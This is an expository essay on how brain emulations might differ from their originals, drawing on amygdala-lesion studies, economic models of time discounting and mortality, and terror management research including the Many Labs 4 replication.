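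Researchers asked SM and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, more than 800 times the outdoor concentration. The dose is not dangerous, but it makes some people panic for up to a minute. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), all three women gasped and tried to pull off their masks, and SM cried for help. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reports that all three said they had feared suffocating and dying, and that this was the first fear SM had felt since childhood.

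Only three of the 12 healthy volunteers panicked, compared with all three patients. The University of Iowa suggests that an intact amygdala may normally hold panic back. That is possible, but the study was very small. If the amygdala made no difference, there would still be about a 4% chance that all three patients were among the six people who panicked. Two of the patients were the German twins, who share all their genes and so hardly count as separate cases.

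The firmer result is that people can panic without a working amygdala. Just before they inhaled the gas, many of the volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up. The patients showed no such fear beforehand. They had lost the dread of something about to happen, although they could still be terrified while it was happening.

Because carbon dioxide affects the body in several ways, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues tested the twins again with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound (*Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, 2016). Both twins became anxious. One had a full panic attack, as did four of 15 healthy women. The other twin reported no breathlessness, although every healthy woman reported some. At lower doses, neither twin noticed changes in her heartbeat or breathing that most healthy women could feel. The amygdala may therefore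 help people notice what their bodies are doing, even if they can panic without it.

An emulation could still feel terror if its amygdala were deleted. Its simulated brainstem would need some reading for carbon dioxide in the blood, even if there was no blood. If the builders mistakenly set that reading too high, the emulation might feel that it was suffocating until the error was fixed, unable to relieve the feeling by breathing.

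### Whether fear needs the amygdala

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in *Seeing Fear* (2018) that researchers read too much into SM's case from the start. In 1994 they reported that she could not recognize fear in other people's faces, which seemed to confirm that the amygdala was the brain's fear center. In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found a simpler reason. SM did not spontaneously look at people's eyes, and wide eyes are the clearest sign of fear in a face. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fear normally.

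In the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, Barrett says that the amygdala "is not necessary to experience or perceive fear." In her view, it alerts the rest of the brain to information worth learning because it may affect the body's future needs, whether that information is threatening, rewarding or simply new. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux told *Nature* that there is plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to reactions to threats, but very little that it generates the conscious feeling of fear.

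The carbon dioxide results support Barrett on whether fear requires an amygdala, but they do not explain why SM was unafraid in the haunted house, where the actors tried hard to get her attention and she was interested in them. Barrett could reply that SM noticed the monsters but had never learned to treat such things as threats. The two accounts are hard to separate in someone who has had the damage for most of her life. Both imply that she would have trouble learning from danger, which may matter more for an emulation than where the feeling of fear arises.

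The South African patients also count against the idea of a fear center. The neuroscientist Jack van Honk and his student David Terburg went there expecting the patients to be fearless like SM. Nautilus reports that they seemed calm but showed heightened fear responses in tests and had high rates of anxiety. One explanation is that the basolateral amygdala normally restrains the central part, which drives fast defensive reactions. If damage removes that restraint but spares the central part, fear increases. Removing part of the circuit could therefore make an emulation more fearful.

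Other symptoms vary too. Becker, Mihov and colleagues note in *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala* that most patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides have trouble recognizing fearful faces, but to different degrees. Another patient may therefore not behave just like SM.

### Losing money

The amygdala also affects decisions that involve no physical danger. Most people dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount, which economists call loss aversion. They measure it with *λ*, the weight a person gives a lost dollar relative to a gained one. A person offered a coin flip that wins *G* dollars or loses *L* will accept if *G > λL*. Someone with a *λ* of 2 turns down a flip that wins $15 or loses $10, although it gains $2.50 on average, while someone with a *λ* of 1 accepts it.

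De Martino and colleagues (2010), in *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, offered a series of gambles to two people whose amygdalae were both damaged and to matched comparison participants. The two patients responded normally to a gamble's average payoff and risk, but they did not show the usual tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

Lacking loss aversion can be profitable. A person who took the $15 bet a hundred times would end up $250 ahead on average. But an emulation that staked its whole computing budget on one such flip would have a 50% chance of being unable to pay for its next hour of existence. An unedited emulation should be as reluctant to lose money as the person scanned, because money would still be useful to it.

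Two patients are too few to establish what the amygdala does in general, and related experiments give less consistent results. *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues, 2010) tested whether two patients chose differently when the same option was described as a gain or a loss. Most people who receive $50 prefer "keep $20" to "lose $30". Brain scans had linked this framing effect to the amygdala, yet the patients showed it as strongly as other people did, although they gambled more overall. Talmi and colleagues concluded that either the amygdala does not cause the framing effect, or Urbach-Wiethe disease does more to the brain than remove the amygdala.

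*Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* found that the twins also behaved less anxiously than 17 healthy women in a computer game that set rewards against a threat. The twins played in Bonn and the other women in Zurich, so differences between the laboratories could have contributed. In a similar game, *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* found that damage to the hippocampus, a neighboring structure important for memory, changed how readily people risked larger losses, while damage to the amygdala did not. That comparison also involved only a few patients. Caution about losses probably depends on several structures, so deleting one might remove only some of that caution.

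### Refusing to sacrifice one person

van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, asked five of the South African patients what they would do in 50 imaginary situations. They compared them with 11 healthy people from the same region, matched for age, intelligence, income, ethnicity and religion. A local assistant tested everyone in their own dialect of Afrikaans. Eighteen of the situations had nothing to do with morality, and there the two groups answered alike. Fifteen asked whether they would sacrifice someone to save others, and in those the patients said yes far less often, by 61 percentage points.

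The table shows the answers to three of these sacrificial dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Healthy people who said yes | Patients who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five | 11 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Kill one person in a vaccine test to save millions | 10 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Encourage a vaccine that protects many people but makes a few ill | More than half | More than half |

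The patients were equally reluctant whether they would have to push the victim or only flip a switch, and whether or not their own lives were among those at stake. In moral dilemmas that did not involve a death, their answers did not differ significantly from those of the healthy group.

van Honk and colleagues explain this with two ways of valuing an action. A model-free system stores a value for the action itself, based on past experience. Killing has a very low value, and the number of people saved does not change it. A model-based system predicts what the action will lead to. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

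*value of action = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome)*

In the trolley problem, the model-based system compares one death with five. Research on rats indicates that this system depends on the basolateral amygdala. Van Honk and colleagues argue that without it, the patients could still feel how bad it is to kill but could not give the lives saved their proper weight. The third dilemma in the table fits this account, because encouraging a vaccine does not feel like killing anyone.

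The patients' own explanations support the same conclusion. They understood that five people would die if they did nothing. Four of the five patients said they still couldn't act because it was too upsetting, or, in their words, it "hurts too much." The fifth said only that her decision felt like the best thing to do. These interviews took place after the test and covered only the trolley problem.

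van Honk and colleagues call the patients' choices irrational, which is more than the data show. Many philosophers also think it wrong to kill an innocent person to save others, and they can follow the arithmetic perfectly well. What is unusual about the patients is that none of them said yes to the trolley problem, where most people do.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few people. If the disease made no difference and 11 of the 16 participants were going to say yes to the trolley problem, all five refusals would come from the patients only once in 4,368 times. Other differences between the patients and their neighbors are harder to rule out. The patients have all lived with a visible illness that sets them apart, and they inherited the mutation from the same small community. They have also adapted to the disease since childhood, in ways that a scan of the calcium in their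 brains can't show.

The result also contradicts the common idea that a mind becomes more calculating when it loses its emotions. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex do become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but these five patients were less willing. An emulation without a basolateral amygdala might therefore be less willing to make that sacrifice than the person it came from.

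### Generosity to friends and strangers

People usually share more with those they feel close to. Psychologists call this decline in generosity with social distance social discounting, and often model it as *v = V / (1 + kN)*, where *v* is the amount given, *V* is what someone would give a person at zero distance, *N* is the social distance, and *k* is how steeply generosity falls. Suppose *V* is $10. With a *k* of 0.05, a person gives $9.52 to their closest friend (*N* = 1) and $2.86 to an acquaintance at distance 50. With a *k* of 0.2, the friend gets $8.33 and the acquaintance gets 91 cents.

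*Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) compared five South African women whose basolateral amygdala was damaged by disease with 16 healthy women from a similar background. Each woman chose eight people, ranging from the person closest to her (distance 1) to a random stranger (distance 100), then decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. The patients gave less overall, and their generosity fell more steeply with distance. Differences in empathy, personality or social network size did not explain this.

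Four of the patients remained generous to the people closest to them. Kalenscher writes in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that the fifth gave little to anyone, including her closest friend. With only five patients, one person like her can noticeably lower the group's average, so it is less certain that the patients were less generous overall than that their generosity declined more steeply with social distance.

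The result seems to conflict with an earlier one from the trust game, in which a player sends money to a partner, the amount is multiplied, and the partner decides how much to return. Van Honk and colleagues had found that the same patients who refused to sacrifice anyone sent strangers twice as much money as healthy people did, without expecting a fair return. Since late 2025 the researchers have asked the women to squeeze a device to earn money for other people. Nautilus reports that healthy people squeeze much harder for those they love than for strangers, whereas the patients squeezed equally hard for both.

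In Scientific American, Kalenscher proposes that people without a basolateral amygdala fall back on simple rules they may have learned in childhood. In the trust game, the rule is that others are trustworthy. In moral dilemmas, it is never to harm anyone, and when dividing money, it is to keep as much as possible unless the other person is very close to them. This could be right, but the explanation could fit many different results. If the patients had shared generously with strangers, a different childhood rule would have explained that equally well. A better test would be for researchers to predict the rule for a new game before anyone played it. The psychologist Elizabeth Phelps, who was not involved in the research, told Nautilus that she finds the wider theory intriguing but is not yet entirely convinced.

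The studies also include fewer patients than they seem to. Van Honk's team excluded people with problems such as alcoholism, which left only a handful of women, and the same few have taken part in one experiment after another. If these women are unusual in some way other than their amygdalas, that could affect all of the results.

They are not callous in daily life either, despite their choices in games. One of the women, Maria, has a job, has raised two sons and was recently caring for two orphans who were apparently unrelated to her. SM once gave her only coat and scarf to a homeless man in midwinter. Kalenscher wonders whether people like Maria help others without giving the usual thought to who is asking, which would make them both dependable and easy to exploit.

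### No dangers or no circuit

An unedited emulation would keep its amygdala and could use it to learn new fears. If an intruder had once altered its memories, it might feel its simulated pulse rise at the first sign of another break-in.

An emulation without an amygdala might understand that intruders are dangerous and still let one in. SM, whose amygdala was damaged, could explain that a snake was dangerous, yet she asked fifteen times to touch it. Removing fear in this way would make sense only if emulations had nothing to be careful about, but they would still have copies to protect and bills to pay. There may be less drastic ways to make them calm, since Jo Cameron hardly feels anxious and has no known damage to this circuit.

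The difference is just as large for decisions about other people. Suppose a runaway program is about to erase five emulations that have no backups, and the only way to stop it is to delete a sixth, which was backed up an hour ago. An unedited emulation might decide that the sixth would lose only an hour of memories, and delete it with some discomfort. An emulation with damage like that of the South African women might understand all of this and still refuse, because deleting someone would hurt too much. It might refuse even if the sixth asked to be deleted.

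## Life expectancy and time discounting

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in ten years. Economists call this time discounting, which means valuing a reward less the later it comes. In 1930, the economist Irving Fisher gave the risk of death as one reason for it, since a person may not live to enjoy a later reward. An emulation with good backups would be much less likely to die before a reward arrived, so it might be more willing to save, study and wait. But people also have reasons for impatience that are unrelated to death, and an emulation would keep most of those.

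### Rewards that might never arrive

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a person dies or a promised reward is lost. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of an animal whose food store a rival might raid and a lender whose debtor might default. If the hazard rate *h* never changes, the chance that the reward is still there after a time *t* is exp(−*ht*), so its value today is:

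*value today = reward × exp(−ht)*

At a hazard rate of 2% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 today, and $100 due in 35 years is worth about $50.

Under this formula, each extra year of waiting reduces the value by the same proportion. People usually discount the first year of a delay much more steeply than the tenth. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that they might do so because they don't know the hazard rate. Suppose someone thinks that low hazard rates are more likely than high ones, and that their beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*. To value a reward, they have to average exp(−*λt*) over every possible hazard rate *λ*, weighted by how likely it is:

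*∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)*

The result is a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The table compares the two formulas for a reward of $100.

| Wait | Hazard known to be 10% a year | Hazard uncertain, averaging 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $90.48 | $90.91 |
| 10 years | $36.79 | $50.00 |
| 50 years | $0.67 | $16.67 |

The two values are almost the same after one year, but after 50 years the value under the uncertain hazard is about 25 times as high. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the hazard rate was low all along.

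Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's choice between two rewards can change when both are delayed by the same amount. At an average hazard of 10%, someone would take $100 now over $108 in a year, because the later sum is worth only about $98 today. But they would choose $108 in eleven years over $100 in ten, because those are worth about $51 and $50 today. Economists often call this pattern irrational. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences*, argue that people's own estimates of the hazard can make it rational.

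But an uncertain hazard does not explain why people change their minds. Someone who has waited ten years without losing either reward has learned that the hazard is probably closer to 5%, and at 5% the $108 is still worth another year's wait. A smoker who resolves to quit on Monday and lights a cigarette on Monday morning has learned nothing new about the hazard. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* also notes that Sozou's explanation leaves out any dislike of waiting itself.

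An emulation that discounted the future only because of danger would become more patient by reasoning from the growing evidence of its safety. If it initially put its average yearly risk of being lost at 5%, with the same kind of uncertainty, its estimate would fall to 3.3% after ten safe years and 0.8% after a hundred.

### What natural selection would favor

Few people estimate their risk of dying before deciding whether to save money. Their impatience may instead have come from natural selection, at a level that suited their ancestors. If so, an unedited emulation would be just as impatient, however safe it was. Several researchers have tried to calculate what level of impatience natural selection would have favored.

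The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considered a mother who can either use a benefit herself or invest it for her daughter, who will receive it one generation later. A daughter shares half of her mother's genes, so the benefit has to double over a generation to be as useful to those genes. If a generation lasts 28.9 years and the population is not growing, the discount rate is:

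*ln 2 / 28.9 ≈ 2.4% a year*

In this model, mortality has surprisingly little effect on patience. Rogers compared populations with life expectancies at birth of about 20 and 80 years and found almost the same discount rates. If population size is constant, a population with higher mortality must also have a higher birth rate. A person in the high-mortality population is less likely to be alive when a delayed benefit arrives, but gains more from it if they survive.

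Rogers calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit five years away by 5.9% a year, because the delay uses up some of her most fertile years. For a benefit 20 years away, the average rate falls to 3.2%, so she should value it at about half of what it would be worth now. Older adults should be more patient about short delays. If these differences in patience depend on how the brain or its hormones change with age, an emulation scanned at 20 might keep the impatience of a 20-year-old indefinitely.

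An emulation's copies would be genetically identical to it, so Rogers's formula gives no discounting between generations. However, the emulation would inherit its impatience from ancestors who had ordinary children.

In *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, Robson and Szentes (2008) accept Rogers's basic idea but reject the prediction of about 2%. That prediction depends on the assumption that the mother divides her resources between herself and her daughter so that a little more would do equal good for either. Robson and Szentes show that such a point need not exist. If the mother does best by transferring nothing, for example, the comparison with her daughter does not determine an interest rate.

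Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derived a discount rate from the timing of births instead. Suppose that 2% of a population die each year and the population still grows by 1%. Someone who puts off having a child for a year has a 2% chance of dying first, and the child will make up a slightly smaller share of a larger population. The delay therefore reduces the value of the birth, in evolutionary terms, by about 3%. If the risks of death are independent between individuals, the rule is:

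*discount rate = death rate + population growth rate*

A fall in the death rate would not necessarily make natural selection favor patience. If people had children at the same ages and rates as before, the population growth rate would rise by as much as the death rate fell, and the discount rate, which is the sum of the two, would stay at 3%. But human numbers hardly grew for most of prehistory, so the ancestral discount rate should have been close to the death rate. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates, based on present-day hunter-gatherers, that the yearly death rate ranged from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds.

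They then show how disasters that strike everyone together can raise the discount rate. Suppose a population grows by 2% a year for decades and then loses half its members to a drought. People descended from early parents become a larger share of the population during the growth, and they keep that share if the drought kills the same fraction of every age group. Natural selection therefore favors the impatience that suits a growing population, even though the population does not grow in the long run. Adding 2% growth to a normal death rate of 1% to 4% gives a discount rate of 3% to 6%.

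Robson and Samuelson also question whether danger is part of people's preferences. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin assume that evolution built the risk of losing a reward into how much people want it. Another possibility is that people want later rewards almost as much as earlier ones, but take the risk into account when they choose. In the first case, an emulation would remain impatient after the danger had gone, while in the second it could become more patient as soon as it believed it was safe. Both could be true of the same person, and it is hard to tell them apart by observing people's everyday choices.

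### How much impatience death can explain

People are more impatient than any of these models predict. Robson and Samuelson cite estimated discount rates as high as 12% to 20% a year, and Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, writes that measured rates are typically above 10%. The table shows the present value of $100 due in ten years at different rates.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Value today | Wait that halves the value |
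|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate of young adults in a rich country | About 0.1% | $99 | 693 years |
| Ancestral death rate at age 10 | 1% | $90 | 69 years |
| Rogers's model | 2.4% | $79 | 29 years |
| Ancestral death rate at age 60 | 4% | $67 | 17 years |
| Measured impatience, lower estimate | 12% | $30 | 6 years |
| Measured impatience, higher estimate | 20% | $14 | 3.5 years |

Present-day death rates account for less than a hundredth of the measured impatience of young adults. If their discounting depended on a correct estimate of their risk of death, removing that risk would lower a discount rate of 12% to 11.9%. Ancestral death rates could account for between a twentieth and a third of measured impatience, but an unedited emulation would keep that part because it copies the brain.

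For short delays, the gap is even larger. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which correspond to yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. A person with a hazard rate of 345% a year would live another three and a half months on average. Sozou's hyperbola doesn't fit these answers well either. If *k* is chosen to match the $20 after a month, people should have asked for $75 after a year and $615 after ten.

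Distrust probably explains part of this. If a researcher promises a student $20 next month, the student may doubt that the researcher will remember to pay, or may expect trouble collecting the money. Nonpayment is also a hazard, but it does not threaten the student's life. An emulation with perfect backups could still doubt a promise from the company that ran it.

People can also need money now. A tenant who is $100 short on the rent may sensibly take $100 today over $200 next month, because an eviction would cost more than the difference. Even people who are not in trouble may prefer money now if they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. An emulation that had to pay for its computing could be in the tenant's position.

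People can be impulsive without believing that death is near. A person may know that a reward will still be available later, have no urgent need for it, and still find it hard to wait when it is in front of them. An emulation that expected to live for centuries could therefore still spend its savings right away.

### What people do when they expect to live longer

People have more reason to invest when they expect to live longer, even if their patience stays the same. Suppose a training course would raise someone's income by $1,000 a year, and that apart from the risk of death they discount the future by 5% a year. The course is worth about $12,600 to them today if they expect to work for 20 more years, and about $17,300 if they expect to work for 40. At a price of $15,000, they would take it only if they expected to work for the full 40 years.

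Researchers have tested this where the risk of death changed for reasons outside people's control. *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, 2009) examines Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when better health care cut deaths in childbirth from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births. Women had about five children on average, so their lifetime risk of dying in childbirth had been around 9%. The decline added 1.5 years to the life expectancy of 15-year-old girls, counting only the years up to age 65.

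Boys did not face the risk of dying in childbirth, so Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney compared girls' schooling with boys' in Sri Lankan districts where maternal deaths had fallen by different amounts. Girls gained 0.11 years of schooling for each additional year of life expectancy. Maternal deaths are useful for testing whether a longer expected life leads to more schooling because they occur after school age and their causes do not make schoolgirls ill. When malaria or hookworm declines, children may attend more simply because they feel better. Nobody recorded whether parents had noticed the fall in maternal deaths and expected their daughters to live longer, which is the main gap in the evidence.

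A study in Malawi did measure such expectations. Life expectancy had fallen sharply because of AIDS, and the government began to offer free antiretroviral drugs in the early 2000s. Baranov and Kohler (2017), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, followed rural households before and after clinics near them started to supply the drugs. They compared people who lived closer to such a clinic with people who lived farther away. By 2010, halving the distance, which for the average person meant living about six kilometers closer, had these effects:

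| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share of people with any savings | Up 10 percentage points |
| Spending on education, per child over three months | Up $2.50 |
| Children's schooling | Up 0.3 years |
| Spending on children's clothes | No clear change |
| Own life expectancy, calculated from people's estimates of their risk of dying | Up 6 years |

People who did not have HIV also saved more, and the drugs' effect on their own health cannot explain their extra saving. They had reason to expect a longer life, because a future infection would be less likely to kill them. The effect on their education spending was about 30% smaller than in the whole sample and was not statistically significant. The researchers had no savings records from before 2006, so they could only estimate whether savings near the clinics had already been rising faster.

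Baranov and Kohler also acknowledge that people near the clinics may have saved more partly because they felt better and worked harder, not only because they expected to live longer. These people worried less about AIDS, and their mental health improved. An emulation that no longer feared death might benefit in the same way, through better mood rather than greater patience.

Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age, provides evidence from people who expect shorter lives. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people with the same initial risk who did and did not carry the mutation. Carriers completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was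 about 1, so a 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with about 10% less college attendance. The disease also affects thinking, sometimes before diagnosis, so some carriers may have left education because studying had become harder.

The three studies agree fairly well. In Malawi, an extra year of a child's life expectancy added about 0.1 years of schooling, almost the same as in Sri Lanka, where the elasticity was between 0.6 and 1. But these results could all occur without people becoming more patient. In Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's model, girls stay in school longer when fewer of them will die young, even though the discount rate is fixed. To find out whether patience had changed, researchers would have to offer people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, both before and after the risk of death fell.

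Saving is even harder to interpret. Baranov and Kohler explain that people who expect to live longer may save more for an old age in which they cannot work, or save less because they expect more years of earning. An emulation that did not age would not need to save for retirement. It might still save in case it went a year without work, since it would have to keep paying for its computing.

These effects cannot continue at the same rate over a much longer life. Baranov and Kohler estimate that each additional year of life expectancy raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. If that held up to 500 years, people would save everything they earned. In the training course example, which uses a discount rate of 5%, doubling the working life from 20 to 40 years adds about $4,700 to the course's value, but extending it from 40 years to forever adds only another $2,700. The distant future is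 worth so little at that rate that an endless life is only slightly better for an investor than an ordinary career. An emulation would start to plan over centuries only if its discount rate also fell.

### Dangers people cannot control

Some researchers think that danger affects patience more directly. Pepper and Nettle (2017), in *The behavioural constellation of deprivation*, argue that poorer people focus more on the present in many areas of life, including health, because they have less control over their lives and so less reason to expect that they will ever collect a delayed reward. One thing they cannot control is what Pepper and Nettle call extrinsic mortality risk, the part of the risk of death that remains whatever a person does.

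Suppose quitting smoking would give someone ten more healthy years after the age of 65. If they have a 90% chance of surviving to 65 despite the dangers they can't control, quitting gains them nine years on average. If polluted air, violence and dangerous work reduce that chance to 60%, it gains them only six. Two people who are equally willing to wait could therefore reasonably make different choices. In three experiments, researchers led people to feel that the main risks of death were either within or beyond their control, and this affected whether they chose a healthy food as a reward. However, choosing a food is a small decision, and reading about risk for a few minutes is very different from growing up in a dangerous place.

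Critics reply that many facts do not fit this explanation. Poor parents are sometimes eager to educate their children, and in some places richer people abuse drugs and alcohol more. People can be so wrong about local death rates that their behavior is hardly a sensible response to them. Others argue that poor people also lose more by waiting. A hungry person has good reason to eat now even if a larger meal tomorrow is certain, and greater safety would not change that.

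People could also become more impatient the more danger they face early in life. Robson and Samuelson mention research in which women in Chicago neighborhoods with higher death rates tended to have children earlier. If growing up among early deaths has a lasting effect on patience, an emulation of someone from such a neighborhood would keep that effect. But these neighborhoods also differ from safer ones in income, schools and jobs, so the comparison can't show that the deaths caused the earlier births.

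A tsunami or a civil war suddenly raises the danger of death, so studies of disasters and violence should help show how life expectancy affects time discounting, but their results conflict. The economist Michael Callen reported in 2015 that Sri Lankan workers exposed to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were more patient than others. In 2017, Alessandra Cassar and colleagues reported that the same tsunami had made people in Thailand less patient. In 2012, Maarten Voors and colleagues found that people in Burundi who were exposed to violence in the civil war discounted the future more steeply.

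The findings may disagree partly because disasters change much more than the risk of dying. They destroy houses and savings, which gives survivors urgent needs, but they can also bring aid or convince people that they should have saved. Researchers also usually study survivors years later, when the danger has often passed. If living through a tsunami can make people either more or less patient, it isn't safe to assume that protection from tsunamis would make them more patient.

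For an emulation, control may matter as much as safety. An emulation might have a very low risk of deletion but depend entirely on a company that could cut its computing budget or move it to other hardware without asking. Under Pepper and Nettle's theory, it would have less reason to save than an emulation that owned its hardware, even if both had the same life expectancy.

### Patience at a thousand times human speed

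An emulation might run much faster than a biological brain. If it ran a thousand times as fast, it would experience a thousand years in each calendar year. Suppose it discounted rewards by 2% for each year it felt, slightly less than the rate in Rogers's model. The value of a reward due in one calendar year would then be:

*exp(−0.02 × 1,000) = exp(−20) ≈ 0.000000002*

The emulation would value a reward one calendar year away at about two billionths of its full value. It would accept $3 now in place of $1 billion next year, even though it would be more patient than most people over each year it experienced. A wait of less than two calendar weeks would halve the value of any reward.

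The table shows how quickly this effect grows and how much it depends on the shape of the discount curve. Both columns give the value of $100 due in one calendar year.

| Running speed | Constant discounting, 2% per felt year | Hyperbolic discounting, *k* = 2% per felt year |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | $98.02 | $98.04 |
| 10 times | $81.87 | $83.33 |
| 100 times | $13.53 | $33.33 |
| 1,000 times | $0.0000002 | $4.76 |

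At human speed, the exponential and hyperbolic discount curves give values two cents apart. At a thousand times human speed, the hyperbolic value is about 23 million times the exponential one. Experiments on people can't show which curve would apply, because no one lives long enough to experience a thousand-year delay.

Discounting that came only from outside dangers would instead depend on calendar time. Fast thinking doesn't make a data center fire more likely in a given calendar year. If such events had a 0.1% chance of destroying an emulation each calendar year, $100 due in one calendar year would be worth $99.90 now, whatever the emulation's speed. For an emulation running a thousand times as fast as a human, the risk per felt year would be about one in a million. Other risks would increase with speed. The same emulation would make a thousand times as many decisions in a calendar year,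 for instance, and any of them could be a ruinous mistake.

A fast emulation's patience would depend heavily on whether it discounted the future in response to danger or because it disliked waiting. If the scan copied a dislike of waiting that builds up with experienced time, the emulation would be extremely impatient by the calendar even if it were perfectly safe. People tend to discount less when they are given the date of a reward than when they are told how long they will have to wait. An emulation might therefore reduce its impatience somewhat by thinking of a reward as coming "next March" rather than after a thousand years of experienced time.

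The emulation could also slow down. If it ran at human speed until the reward arrived, the wait would feel like one year, and the $100 would still be worth $98 to it. If it paused completely, it would feel no wait, but it would miss a thousand years of experience and work, and could not respond while paused if someone tried to steal or alter it.

Fast emulations might therefore be poorly suited to slow human projects. Someone who hired one to look after a forest for 50 years would be asking it to care about trees 50,000 felt years in the future. Regular wages would help, but even with daily pay, the emulation would wait almost three felt years between payments.

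## Reminders of death and the defense of one's worldview

The people in Malawi who expected longer lives still knew they would die eventually. According to terror management theory, this knowledge affects people's morality and politics as well as their plans, because it makes them hold on to the values of their culture. An emulation might live for centuries, but it would know someone could delete it. If the theory is right, the emulation's moral judgments could depend on how often it thought about being deleted.

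### How the theory connects death with morality

The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in 1986 from the ideas of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Like other animals, people try to stay alive, but they can also think about the future. The introduction *Terror Management Theory* explains that they therefore realize death is inevitable and could come at any time, for reasons they cannot foresee or control.

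Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, describe how people are thought to cope with the resulting anxiety. A cultural worldview, meaning a shared set of beliefs about what the world is like and how to live in it, can present the world as a place where bad things do not happen to good people. It can also promise immortality, either literal, as in heaven, or symbolic, as when a person contributes to a nation that will outlast them. But a worldview protects only those who meet its standards, so people also need self-esteem, the belief that they meet those standards.

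People find it easier to believe in a worldview when others share it. Someone who breaks a moral rule raises the possibility that the rule is not valid, and most people would rather conclude that the rule-breaker is bad. Under the theory, people who have just been reminded of their own death, an experimental condition psychologists call mortality salience, should punish offenders more harshly and give larger rewards to those who uphold their values.

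### The judges and the bail

Rosenblatt and colleagues tested the prediction about punishment on 22 municipal court judges in a large southwestern American city. Half of the judges wrote about how the thought of their own death made them feel and what would happen to them as they physically died. All of them then read a realistic case file about a woman accused of prostitution and set her bail. The judges who had written about death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

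A bad mood probably did not cause the difference, because the two groups scored about the same on a mood checklist. But with about 11 judges in each group, one or two very high amounts could have raised the average a lot. The difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.8.

A second experiment with 78 students compared the third who disapproved of prostitution most with the third who disapproved least. The table shows the average bail they set.

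| Attitude to prostitution | Reminded of death | Not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable | $414 | $78 |
| Favorable | $146 | $118 |

The reminder affected bail only among students who disapproved of prostitution, as the theory predicts. Oddly, without the reminder, these students set lower bail than those with a favorable attitude. The difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but if chance lowered their figure of $78, it also exaggerated the effect of thinking about death.

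In a third experiment, students reminded of death recommended a larger reward for a woman who had helped the police catch a mugger, so the reminder did not simply make people harsh. *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990) extended the research to how people react to those who support or threaten their worldview. Hundreds of experiments followed.

In 2010 Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 of these experiments. The average correlation between being reminded of death and reacting as predicted was 0.35, according to *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023). That corresponds to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person reminded of death would react more strongly than a randomly chosen control participant about 70% of the time. Some studies of older adults found weaker effects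 or the opposite effect, in which reminders of death made people more egalitarian. If this comes from experience rather than aging tissue, a very old emulation might react less too.

### Many Labs 4

The project reported in *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) began as a test of whether replications succeed more often when the original scientists help. The researchers needed an effect that seemed solid but might require expertise to produce. They chose one from a 1994 experiment in which Americans read one essay praising the United States and another criticizing it. Those who had thought about their own death favored the patriotic essay's author more strongly than a control group did.

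Twenty-one American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure developed with the original authors and other experts, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group reproduced the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the timing may have been a problem, because the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. At least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study then.

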